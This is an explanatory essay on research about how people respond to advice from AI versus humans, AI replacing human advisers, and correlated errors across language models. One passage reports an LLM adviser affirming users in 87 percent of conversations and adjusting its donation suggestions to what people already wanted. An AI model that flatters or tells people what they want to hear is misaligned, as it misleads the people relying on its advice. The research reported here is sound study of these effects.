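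The experiment can't exclude a modest effect, such as a loss of 2.89 points, which would be about 30 percent of the average change in opinion. When the researchers left out people who didn't believe the label, the estimated loss rose to 1.82 points, just short of statistical significance. Older participants did seem to discount the AI, by around 3 points.

To judge a law that requires labels on AI text, it is more useful to compare the AI label with no label, since human text would usually have none. That difference was only 0.11 points. But the data are from 2024, few people have strong views on the topics, and the word "expert" may have helped the AI. The opinions were also about what governments should do, and nobody had to act on them.

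In another experiment, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) asked people to answer a question and say how confident they were, then showed them advice that could be right or wrong and let them revise their answer. The advice was the same whether it was labelled "human" or "AI". Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, re-examined data from four of the experiment's tasks and found what they call suggestive evidence that people revised their answers in much the same way under both labels.

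Kovach and colleagues also point out that all such designs have a problem, because researchers can give human and machine advice the same content only by lying about the source or by choosing human advisers whose advice happens to match the machine's. Human advisers chosen this way aren't typical, so participants who expect typical ones may misjudge the advice they get.

### Instructions that people should refuse

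So far it has seemed bad when a label makes people less willing to follow instructions. If the instructions are harmful, it is good.

Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2024) studied how advice affects cheating in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*. Their 1,572 participants read advice, rolled a die in private and reported the number, earning more for higher numbers. Advice that encouraged dishonesty made people report higher numbers, but advice that encouraged honesty didn't make them more honest. AI-written and human-written advice had similar effects, whether or not participants were told which they were reading.

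*Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors* (Lanz, Briker and Gerpott, 2023), however, reports four experiments in which people were consistently less likely to carry out unethical instructions from an AI supervisor than from a human one. This seems to be partly because they saw less of a mind behind the AI's instructions. The experiments had 1,701 participants in total, and one experiment had real money at stake.

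The difference between advice and orders may explain why these results differ. The people rolling the die stood to gain from cheating, so they may have needed only an excuse, which a program can supply as well as a person can. An employee who carries out an unpleasant order may do so mainly because of who gave it, so she has less reason to obey an AI if it has less authority over her. This explanation is only a guess, because neither experiment compared the same harmful instruction given as advice and as an order.

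A label that makes people less willing to follow any plan does some good and some harm. Suppose that 70 of every 100 plans are sound, and that putting a machine's name on a plan cuts the share of people who follow it from 80 to 60 percent, whether or not it is sound. Out of 100 people, 14 fewer then follow a sound plan and 6 fewer follow an unsound one. The label does more harm than good unless following an unsound plan hurts at least 2.3 times as much as following a sound one helps, which might well be true for a dose of chemotherapy.

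### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who noticed that people often choose a human forecaster over a statistical algorithm that predicts better. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* reports their main result, which is that in forecasting tasks with money at stake, people who had seen the algorithm make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even in a task where the human forecasters made nearly twice as much error.

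The term "algorithm appreciation" comes from a 2019 paper by Logg and colleagues. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) defines it as following identical advice more readily when it comes from an algorithm than from a human. In one of Logg's tasks, people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, saw another estimate, and could then change their own. They moved further toward the same estimate when they thought an algorithm, rather than a person, had produced it.

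The two findings are compatible. Logg's participants had not watched the algorithm fail, and many people may expect machines to be nearly perfect until they see a mistake. The experiments also measured different things. Logg tested the effect of the label by keeping the advice fixed and changing the name, while Dietvorst and his colleagues let people choose between forecasters whose forecasts differed.

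Writers disagree on what counts as algorithm aversion. According to *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, some use the term only when the algorithm is recognisably the best option, while others use it whenever people disapprove of an algorithm that might be better. On the stricter definition, a patient who rejects an untested chatbot's treatment plan isn't showing algorithm aversion and may just be careful.

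Ignoring good advice from a machine isn't enough to show aversion to machines either, because earlier research found that people also give too little weight to good advice from humans. In the main experiment by Kovach and colleagues, 377 Americans guessed whether people in photographs were over 21. Their own guesses were right 61 percent of the time, and an AI assistant's were right 76 percent of the time. Participants left their estimates unchanged in 78.6 percent of cases, often when the AI had agreed with them, but overall they gave its advice too little weight. Nobody can tell how much of this neglect is due to the adviser being a machine without a comparison group that sees the same advice under a human name.

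### What predicts the direction

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, tried to reconcile the two findings by combining 163 studies that compared people's preferences for AI and for humans. The studies covered 93 kinds of decision, from detecting fraud to diagnosing cancer. Coders rated how capable AI seems at each kind of decision and how much each seems to need attention to the individual. The researchers predicted that people would prefer AI only when it seems more capable than humans and the decision seems to need little attention to the individual.

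The table gives average preferences in standard deviations, from a version of the analysis that leaves out eight outliers. Positive numbers mean people preferred AI.

| | Task seems impersonal | Task seems personal |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable | +0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI seems less capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

The pattern fits the prediction. Co-author Jackson Lu says in MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) that people want a recruiter or doctor who can see them as distinct from others. The prediction also fits several of the experiments that kept the content fixed. Naming a machine as the source helped when the task was sharing out pick lists, which is impersonal work that computers seem good at, but hurt when the instructions were advice about one's own health, which is personal.

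Results vary widely around these averages. Even for impersonal tasks at which AI seems capable, Qin and colleagues estimate that 80 percent of comparable studies would find values between −0.14 and +0.67, so some would find a slight preference for humans. Many of the combined studies asked people which source they would prefer, so the averages don't isolate the effect of the label.

Fear of losing one's job also seems to matter. MIT's account reports that people in countries with lower unemployment are more favourable to AI. This fits the call-centre experiment, where employees who thought AI was coaching them worried more about losing their jobs. That worry may help explain why the AI name hurt in the call centre but not in the warehouse, although the warehouse workers could have had similar worries.

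*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025), another meta-analysis, covers two decades of consumer experiments with 76,142 people. On average, they preferred humans to AI by 0.21 standard deviations. The preference was weaker in business and management than in transport and public safety, and it has shrunk over time. For judgments of competence and performance, it is close to zero in the most recent years. People may therefore react less strongly to the same label now than they did in older experiments.

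The two meta-analyses disagree about robots. Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative reactions to AI with a physical body, while Qin and colleagues found that people were more favourable to physical robots than to invisible algorithms. The mix of studies may explain the disagreement, since a robot that serves food and a self-driving car both have bodies. Whether a machine has a body doesn't yet reliably predict how people react to it.

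Findings also conflict on how the difficulty of a task matters. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* reports that harder tasks increase people's reliance on an algorithm relative to advice from other people. In one of the two experiments in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, people agreed less with AI advice when the case was difficult. In both experiments, they also took longer to evaluate advice from AI. The proposed explanation is that people want more evidence before they accept or reject a machine's advice. If so, a machine's name can make readers check advice more carefully, which would be useful when the machine is often wrong.

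How much weight people give a machine's advice also depends on how accurate they think that particular machine is. In the experiment with the photographs, participants who thought the AI was ten percentage points more accurate gave its advice about a tenth more weight than average. Those who were more confident in their own judgment gave it less. But telling half of the participants how accurate the AI was barely changed how they used it. Publishing a success rate may therefore not be enough for a company that wants people to follow sound machine advice.

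### Whether attitudes predict behaviour

Dong and colleagues also surveyed 488 people in the UK, and 66 percent disapproved of replacing human managers with AI. That rose to 73 percent when the manager's job included understanding people's feelings. Yet the Mechanical Turk workers who were actually judged by an algorithm behaved like those judged by a human.

Dong and colleagues give several reasons why imagined reactions may be too negative. People tend to overestimate how strongly and for how long they will feel something. Those who have never had an AI manager may rely on news stories, which are mostly negative. When asked how they would feel after some experience, they may instead answer the easier question of whether they want to change now. In earlier studies of job interviews, people expected an AI interviewer to be less fair, but others who did simulated interviews with either an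 AI or a human rated the two about equally fair.

Surveys inside companies that already use AI managers may instead overstate satisfaction. Workers who fear for their jobs could exaggerate how satisfied they are, and those who most disliked the system may already have left.

A person can also object to AI managers and still work hard for one, particularly if there is a bonus. In the survey, people gave their views on whether AI should replace human managers, while the experiment measured how carefully people filled in a form. So the lack of a difference in behaviour doesn't show that the objections were confused or insincere. Dong and colleagues warn that this result doesn't justify using AI managers without telling the workers.

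Larger collections of evidence show the same gap. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 people, which compared AI and human communicators. AI was less effective than humans at changing what people said they intended to do, but equally effective at changing what they did. In one-way communication, such as a newscast, AI had more effect on behaviour than humans did. Zehnle and colleagues likewise found that people are less averse to AI in more realistic experiments.

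Asking people in advance therefore seems to exaggerate how badly they will react to a machine's name. Their views after working with it may be more informative. The warehouse workers thought the machine was fairer and worked faster for it, and the call-centre employees trusted the AI's feedback less and corrected fewer of their mistakes.

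## What happens when a machine replaces the human adviser

When a clinic or an office replaces a human adviser with a machine, it changes the information behind the advice, the questions people answer and the advice itself, as well as who or what gives it.

The effect of switching to a machine also depends on where people got their advice before. A program might do better than a leaflet but worse than a good mentor, and a shopkeeper who has never had a mentor may care only about the first comparison. Few studies put a human and a machine in the same role and measure the results. Many compare the machine with a search engine, a printed guide or another conversation with AI, and some record only what people thought of the advice.

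### Local knowledge

In the second half of 2023, Peru's environmental enforcement agency tested an algorithm that assigned cases to its legal analysts, a task previously done by team leaders. The analysts prepare cases against companies that may have broken environmental rules. After the agency notifies a company of the charges, it normally has nine months to reach a decision, and it must drop the case if it runs out of time. The agency had a large backlog and built the algorithm to help clear it.

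*Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) describes how the algorithm assigned cases to analysts. The algorithm treated the job as a "knapsack problem", which means filling a bag of limited size with the most useful set of items. Here the bags were the analysts' working hours. The assignments were based on each case's complexity, its deadline and the time each stage was likely to take, and were aimed at finishing as much work as possible while spreading it evenly.

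The algorithm generated lists of cases for every analyst. The agency then erased the lists for a randomly chosen group of analysts and asked managers to distribute those cases as they saw fit. The final sample had 1,405 cases, with 39 analysts working from managers' lists and 56 from the algorithm's.

By the end of the year, analysts with managers' lists had finished 44.1 percent of their cases, compared with 37.8 percent for analysts with the algorithm's lists. After adjusting for differences between the analysts and between the cases, Ferreira and Cermeño León estimate the gap at about 5 percentage points. If the algorithm made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about 7 percent of the time, so the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive.

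Managers seem to have done better because they gave hard cases to experienced analysts. When managers assigned the work, an experienced analyst's cases were about 15 percentage points more likely to be complex than other analysts' cases. When the algorithm assigned it, the difference was only 3 points.

An example with invented figures shows how ignoring experience when assigning cases could matter. Suppose an experienced analyst has a 60 percent chance of finishing a hard case on time and a 70 percent chance with an easy one, while a newcomer's chances are 30 and 65 percent. If the experienced analyst takes the hard case and the newcomer takes the easy one, they finish 1.25 cases on time on average. If they swap, they finish only 1. An algorithm that ignores experience will choose each arrangement half the time and average 1.125, which is about 6 percentage points per case lower than the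 better arrangement, even though both split the workload just as evenly.

The agency's results fit this explanation. The algorithm made almost no difference to simple cases, and nearly all the loss was in complex ones. But the estimate for complex cases is imprecise, and another analysis in the same paper found no significant difference between the two kinds of case.

Ferreira and Cermeño León emphasise what managers learn by working with people and the agency doesn't record, such as how well someone writes or copes with a deadline. But the agency did record years of experience. It ran the algorithm in June, before it had hired 34 of the analysts, so the algorithm couldn't have matched cases to them. A later run that used everyone's experience might have lost less. The managers had fewer analysts to think about than usual, and may have matched cases more carefully than they could for the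 whole office.

Workers in the Alibaba experiment picked goods faster when they thought an algorithm had assigned their lists. A manager had much less to know in that setting, since one list of 20 items is presumably much like another, and the same rule assigned the lists in both groups anyway.

The Peruvian algorithm also suggested dates for finishing each stage of a case, and the agency again randomized which cases displayed them. Showing the dates raised timely completion by about 4 points. The gain was 5.3 points among analysts with managers' lists and 0.5 among those with the algorithm's lists, though the difference could be due to chance. Part of the gain may have come from analysts prioritizing some cases at the expense of others. Still, these machine-made instructions seem to have helped when a manager had already decided who should do what.

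Neither the algorithm's lists nor its dates had a detectable effect on the size of fines or on how often companies appealed. Only cases that got far enough have these outcomes, so the results mainly suggest that neither group worked much more carelessly than the other.

### When workers depart from the instructions

Workers also know things that an algorithm doesn't, and can use that knowledge by departing from its instructions. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* examines packers at Alibaba's warehouses, where an algorithm tells them which items to put in which box and in what order. The packers departed from its instructions for 5.8 percent of packages.

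Some of these departures were improvements, because the packer had information the algorithm lacked. She might see that a coat folds up smaller than its listed size. In other cases, the packer was unable or unwilling to follow the instructions precisely. Six items may fit into a small box in only one arrangement, and the packer may be tempted to use a bigger box instead. Overall, the departures made packing slower.

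If a company forbade all departures from the instructions, it would also lose the improvements workers make. The researchers instead developed an algorithm that predicted which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box and adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance. When they randomly assigned orders to the old or new algorithm, the new one reduced the share of these packages that workers moved to a larger box from 29.5 to 23.8 percent and cut average packing time by 4.5 percent.

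Replacing instructions with ones people are more likely to follow can save time, even if the original instructions would be faster if everyone followed them. Suppose a package takes 60 seconds to pack in the small box and 65 in the large one, but 80 if the packer tries the small box and gives up. If 30 percent of packers give up, recommending the small box leads to an average of 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 80 = 66 seconds, so recommending the large box from the start is faster.

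A good supervisor might learn the same thing by watching people pack. The experiment can't show whether she would do it better than an algorithm, because both groups got their instructions from one. But it measured packing time directly, and it shows that a machine can be designed to account for how people will carry out its instructions.

### Lower pay without complaint

Unlike a packer who thinks an instruction is wrong, a worker can't ignore a rating that sets her pay. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) tested AI managers in the video game Minecraft. Each of the 382 workers had three ten-minute attempts at making an iron pickaxe. After each attempt, a manager rated the worker as a beginner, intermediate or advanced, which earned the worker nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents. The manager was a skilled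 human player, one of two AI systems, or a human who received an AI's recommendation.

Human managers paid an average of 29 cents per attempt. An AI that applied principles set by people paid 18 cents, and one trained on people's assessments of gameplay videos paid 11 cents. Most of the difference came from the top rating, which human managers gave to 46 percent of attempts and each AI gave to 1 percent.

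Workers under the first AI considered their ratings about as fair as workers under human managers did, and they reported similar motivation. Under the second AI, which paid even less, perceived fairness and motivation both fell. The researchers think people take a low rating less personally when it comes from a machine, and they warn that employers could use this to cut pay without protest.

There may also be a less worrying explanation. The first AI rated 88 percent of attempts as intermediate, and 61 percent of workers had already rated themselves intermediate, so for many of them the AI's rating matched their own. Workers also couldn't see that people with human managers earned about 60 percent more. If they had known, they might have judged the fairness of their own pay differently.

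The pay in this experiment was real, but fairness and motivation were self-reported. The managers also only rated the work. The researchers had switched off the chat between managers and workers, so a worker couldn't ask why she had received a low rating or how to improve.

### Getting the right help from a conversation

Being able to ask and answer questions matters a good deal in medicine. A patient with chest pain may not know to mention whether the pain comes on after meals or when climbing stairs. A doctor would ask, but a program may have only what the patient typed.

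*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK. Participants read scenarios written by doctors about people such as a young man who gets a severe headache after a night out and a new mother who is constantly exhausted and out of breath. They had to work out what might be wrong and what to do about it, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital. Some participants used an LLM, while the control group used online searches, their own judgment or other ordinary sources.

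Participants who used an LLM made no better decisions than the control group, although the models did well on medical tests without human users. Participants often didn't know what information to give the model, and small changes in how they worded a question could produce very different answers. The answers also tended to combine good and bad recommendations, which participants had trouble telling apart.

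These problems can add up even if the model is very good. Suppose it gives the right advice 95 percent of the time when it has all the relevant facts, but only 50 percent of the time when an important one is missing. If 60 percent of people mention that fact, the right advice appears in 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 77 percent of conversations. If people then pick it out from the rest of the answer 80 percent of the time, only about 62 percent of people end up with the right advice, compared with the 95 percent the model would score on a test that gave it every fact.

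A doctor could help with both steps by asking for the missing fact and then making one clear recommendation. But the trial had no group that consulted a doctor, so it doesn't show how much people lose by using a chatbot instead. Participants also made decisions about somebody else's symptoms. Real patients would know more about their own condition than a short scenario contains, but might also be more frightened.

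The trial's results appeared in February 2026, and its models are older than those people use now. A newer model might be better at noticing missing information and asking for it. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on triage, or deciding how urgently someone needs care. It re-examines an earlier finding that a consumer health AI recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 51.6 percent of emergencies (33 of 64 answers). All 64 answers were to variations on four cases, two about asthma attacks and two about a dangerous complication of diabetes, so consistent mistakes on one condition would be enough to produce a failure rate of 50 percent.

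The paper concludes that a test's format, as well as the model's ability, affects how many failures researchers find. But it scored the models' answers to written cases, while the difficulties in the Oxford trial arose when people had to describe a case and interpret the reply. A better score on written cases doesn't show that these difficulties have gone away. Repeating the trial with current models, and with a group that talks to a nurse or doctor, would provide much better evidence.

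### An adviser that people like

People preferred talking to the machine when the decision was simpler and there were no medical facts to leave out. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some discussed the decision in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some did so with another participant, and some had no discussion. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

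Participants rated the LLM as more trustworthy and rational than the human advisers, and its advice as more convincing, each by more than 0.9 standard deviations. The LLM wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for the humans, and gave reasons for its recommendations more often. It also affirmed what the person was doing in 87 percent of conversations. The human advisers did so in 47 percent, even though they, unlike the Reddit readers in the earlier comparison, had much the same instructions as the LLM.

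None of this clearly affected how much people gave. The average donation was £25.80 after talking to the LLM, £28.30 after talking to a human and £30.40 with no advice, and the differences were not statistically significant. But the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. A rough calculation from the reported results suggests that, compared with no advice, the LLM could have lowered donations by as much as £10 or raised them by about £1.

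Maier and colleagues explain the similar donations partly by what the advisers recommended. When they named an amount, it averaged £36.70 for the LLM and £35.90 for the humans. The human advisers came from the same pool of people as those they advised, so it isn't surprising that they had similar ideas about how much to give. The LLM's suggestions are more surprising, because when the researchers asked it to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity 20 times out of 20. In conversation it seems to have adjusted to what people already wanted. (Both kinds of adviser had also read an example in which someone keeps £50 and donates £47, which may have brought their suggestions closer together.)

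On this account, an adviser that adapts to people may be pleasant to talk to but have little effect on what they do. The AI that raised donations to Save the Children in the persuasion experiments had instructions to persuade, while this adviser had only a description of the decision and a request to stay on topic.

The human advisers were also strangers with no special knowledge of charities. A friend who knows how much someone can afford, or who has given to the same charity for years, might have had more influence than either the human or the machine advisers. Only 64 percent of the people with a human adviser believed they were talking to a human, although the main results were the same among those who did.

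People report following an AI's advice about their own lives. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) asked 2,302 people in the UK to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group chatted about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice.

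But 59.5 percent of the control group also said they had followed its advice. Their conversations about hobbies included suggestions too, and people can presumably agree easily that they tried a new recipe or went for a longer walk. The difference of about 16 percentage points is therefore a better measure of what the personal conversations added, though it also relies on people's own reports.

Reported advice-following rose from 73.6 to 77.7 percent when GPT-4o had details about a person, such as their age and answers to questions about the problem. People with access to this tailored advice also had slightly better well-being at the follow-up than those who got general advice. These gains could be larger with a program that remembers months of conversations, since a questionnaire provides only a small part of what a friend would know.

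People weren't noticeably more careful when more was at stake. Even among those who described their problem as very severe, 62 percent said they had followed the advice. The researchers had added a filter that replaced potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them, and ordinary chatbot users might not have that protection. GPT-4o is also an old model now.

The advice produced no lasting gain in well-being compared with the chat about hobbies. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the control group, perhaps because they had just spent 20 minutes thinking about it. This difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who said they had followed the advice reported greater improvements than those who hadn't, but this was also true of the control group. Somebody who is ready to make changes may follow more advice and also feel better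 for other reasons.

This trial had no human adviser, so it can't show whether people would have done better with one. It also doesn't show that talking to AI is useless, because everyone talked to the same AI. A comparison with a careers adviser, a friend or no conversation at all might have come out differently.

### Choosing among suggestions

An average effect can also be near zero because some people gained and others lost. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) found this among 640 small-business owners in Kenya. Half of the owners could ask an assistant based on GPT-4 any business question over WhatsApp, and the other half received written business guides. The assistant usually answered with three to five suggestions, and owners could type a number to read more about one.

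The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the assistant had no detectable average effect on revenue and profit. But owners whose businesses had been performing below the median did nearly 10 percent worse with it, while the others may have done over 15 percent better.

Both groups asked similar questions and received similar answers, but they seem to have differed in which suggestions they carried out. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' own account in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that the weaker businesses were more likely to act on general suggestions such as cutting prices or spending more on advertising. The stronger ones chose changes that suited their situation. For example, the owner of an internet café began renting out gaming accessories, and a car-wash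 owner started selling cold drinks to waiting customers.

A price cut could reduce a shop's profit even if it sells more. Suppose a shop buys loaves for 80 shillings each and sells 100 a day at 100 shillings each, for a daily profit of 2,000 shillings. If it lowers the price to 90 shillings, it earns half as much per loaf and has to sell 200 a day to make the same profit. If sales rise to 130, the shop will look busier, but its profit will fall to 1,300 shillings.

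In the earlier treatment-plan example, a pharmacist reviewed the program's advice before it reached the patient. Here the owners had to judge the advice themselves, and the average owner had nearly two dozen suggestions to sort through. Those who most needed advice may have been the least able to tell which suggestions were good. A mentor who visited the shop could have pointed out that its prices were already low, but the control group had guides instead of mentors, so the experiment doesn't test this. Hardly anyone used the guides. Of the 640 owners, only one directly mentioned them when describing changes to their business.

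The owners reported their own revenue and profit over two months, and the explanation based on their choices comes from an exploratory analysis of messages and survey answers. The difference in results between weaker and stronger businesses is therefore better established than the reason for it.

### Advice about money

In Kenya, similar questions got similar advice, but the way people ask can also change the advice they get. *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, by Vereckey, describes research in which Taha Choukhmane of MIT and his colleagues asked 1,000 adults to write their own requests for advice on spending and investing. The researchers gave these requests to GPT-5.2, GPT-5.6 or Gemini 3 Flash, and simulated what would happen if people followed the answers from age 22 to 89.

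The advice was mostly sensible. It included saving while working, spreading investments widely, and holding fewer shares after the age of 45. It was worse at responding to changes. For example, people who had lost their jobs were advised to cut spending too sharply, even if they had savings. The advice was better when requests were more detailed and included facts such as income, savings and job status.

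People with less experience using AI for financial advice would have almost $100,000 (about 6 percent) less at age 60 than more experienced users, because the models advised them to save less. Women would have about $50,000 less than men, mainly because the models recommended that they hold fewer shares. About two-thirds of this gap came from differences in how women and men wrote their requests. The rest appeared when the researchers changed only the stated sex of the person asking.

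A machine's instructions can therefore depend on how the reader is labelled. It is less clear whether this harmed the women. Holding fewer shares usually means lower average returns but also less risk, a trade-off some people would reasonably choose. Human advisers might also treat men and women differently, but the simulation included none for comparison.

It also assumed that people would do exactly what the models told them. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* suggests that their willingness to do so may depend partly on style. The study presented the same financial advice in the styles of an AI assistant, a professional planner and an online forum. The 285 participants rated the planner's style above the AI's on nine of ten measures, including trust and willingness to rely on the advice. Even without labels, the planner's style scored higher on eight of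 them. So a company that gives its program a human name might still lose some readers because of how the program writes. However, the participants only gave opinions about short texts and did not invest any money.

*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring what people do. In spring 2024, 400 employees in South Korea divided an imaginary pension balance among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on how the investments performed. They then saw one of two portfolios recommended by AI, a riskier one from GPT-4 Turbo or a more cautious one from GPT-4o, and could change their own. Both models had received the same information about the products.

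Eighty-one percent of participants changed their portfolios. Nearly all of them moved toward the recommendation, but on average only about halfway. Across all participants, including those who changed nothing, about 37 percent of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into the final portfolios. If one model had recommended putting 60 percent of the money in shares and the other 20 percent, the two groups would have ended up about 15 percentage points apart.

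The riskier recommendation led people to take more risk and expect higher returns. It made no detectable difference to their Sharpe ratio, the extra return an investment is expected to earn for the risk it carries. No group had a human adviser, but the comparison between the two models still matters. Every participant knew that the advice came from AI, but nobody knew which model had produced it, so two people who thought they were getting the same kind of advice could end up with quite different pensions. Adding a short explanation of the recommendation did not detectably change how closely people followed it.

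## Many people following one source

In the pension experiment, one employee's portfolio had no effect on anyone else's. Outside an experiment, a program may advise thousands of people who share hospitals, roads and a job market. The source of the advice can then change the overall outcome, even if each piece of advice is as good as a human's.

### Failures that come together

Suppose 1,000 clinics each follow a rule for treating some illness, and every rule has a 1 percent chance of being wrong. In one country, each clinic's own doctor writes the rule, and the doctors' errors are independent. In another, all the clinics use the same rule from one program. Either way, 10 clinics on average follow a wrong rule, and a patient at any given clinic faces the same 1 percent risk.

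If the 1,000 clinics err independently, the number that fail is nearly always close to 10, and the chance that more than 30 fail is less than one in ten million. If they all follow the shared rule, there is a 99 percent chance that none fail and a 1 percent chance that all of them do.

The variance of the number of failures measures this difference:

Var(failures) = n p(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

n is the number of clinics, p is the chance that each one fails, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the failures of any two. The first part, n p(1 − p), is the variance if the clinics fail independently. The bracket accounts for clinics failing together, and it contains n − 1 because each clinic forms a pair with every other one. When ρ is 0, one clinic's failure doesn't change the chance that another fails, and when ρ is 1, they always fail together. In general, if one clinic fails, the chance that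 a second also fails is p + ρ(1 − p).

| Correlation ρ | Chance that a second clinic fails if the first does | Standard deviation of the number of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 2% | 10.4 |
| 0.1 | 10.9% | 31.6 |
| 0.4 | 40.6% | 63.0 |
| 1 | 100% | 99.5 |

A correlation of 0.01 between two clinics would be hard to notice, but it more than triples the standard deviation because it applies to nearly half a million pairs.

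Whether the spread matters depends on how the harm adds up. If 1,000 failures are 100 times as bad as 10, the average harm is the same in both countries. But harm can grow faster than the number of failures, because the other 990 clinics can take the patients when only 10 fail, and none can when all 1,000 do. If harm grows with the square of the number of failures, it averages about 110 units with independent errors and 10,000 with the shared rule. Second opinions also lose their value when clinics share a rule, just as a second pharmacist adds nothing if she misses the same errors as the first.

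### How often different models make the same mistake

The second country could buy programs from several companies, but this helps only if the programs make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong pick the same wrong answer. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company picked the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed.

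Models should be compared with people as well as with random choice, because people also tend to choose the same tempting wrong answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3. Averaging n forecasts whose errors have an average correlation of ρ is equivalent to averaging about n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent ones. Three forecasts with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasts, and three with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1. But the human figures come from other questions, and some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes nearly every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

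Newer models share errors too. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better. Leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as models within Google's Gemini line. Between leading models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download, the average correlation was only 0.07. A clinic that wants an independent check might therefore gain more from a different kind of model than from another company's leading model, although the open-weight models were less accurate on this test.

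Pairwise correlations can't show how often everything fails at once. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 clinics share a rule and the other 900 have independent ones. The average correlation is about 0.01, and there is a 1 percent chance that roughly 110 clinics fail. The correlation would be about the same if the clinics were independent except for a one-in-10,000 chance of a disaster that hits all of them. The number of failures has nearly the same variance in both cases, but the worst case is about nine times as large in the second.

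In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems. That is 5.2 percent, more than twice the rate their pairwise correlations predicted. With only 17 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent.

Some apparent shared errors are mistakes in the test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that models had agreed on some "wrong" answers because the questions were flawed. Flawed questions don't seem to explain most shared errors, though. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), an audit flagged 5.5 percent of the estimation questions as possibly having wrong answer keys, and removing them changed the models' average shared error by only 5.3 percent.

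Taking a vote among models may not help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4 percent of questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, but the majority was right on only 84.3 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time, so a wrong answer often won the vote.

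### Advice that stops working when everyone takes it

Sometimes advice fails only because so many people follow it. Suppose 3,000 drivers can take either of two roads into a city. Road A takes 20 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars on it, and road B always takes 35 minutes. If road A is empty, a navigation program can correctly recommend it to one driver, or to a thousand. But if it sends all 3,000 down road A, the trip takes 50 minutes, when splitting them evenly between the roads would get everyone there in 35. A popular radio presenter who recommended road A could cause the same jam.

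A shared source can also do better than drivers who choose for themselves. If it sends only 750 cars down road A, they take 27.5 minutes and the rest take 35, for an average of 33.1. Separate advisers would struggle to arrange this, because none would know how many drivers the others had sent down A. But a driver told to take road B could save more than seven minutes by ignoring the advice. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) cites a proof that, in models where each driver is a negligible part of the traffic, recommendations can't improve on the balance drivers reach by themselves if everyone follows them only out of self-interest. Drivers who make the trip every day might still agree to take turns, with each using road A one day in four.

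Whether a real program relieves traffic depends on what its developers designed it to do. Li and Saad (2020), in *Reducing urban traffic congestion due to localized routing decisions*, note that most navigation apps aim to minimise each driver's own travel time, regardless of other drivers' routes. They point to simulations in which congestion falls when some drivers follow centrally planned advice.

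In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested how groups respond to a shared message. In each round, 50 AI agents running on GPT-5.4 mini chose between two identical roads, where trips would take 60 minutes if the agents split evenly. When the agents got a tip naming the road that had been less crowded the day before, the average trip took 64 minutes. The researchers then added a sentence warning that many drivers would see the tip and switch. About 96 percent of the agents took the same road, avoiding the nearly empty one, and the average rose to 95 minutes. Any agent on the crowded road could have saved more than an hour by switching alone, but the pattern lasted for all 100 rounds.

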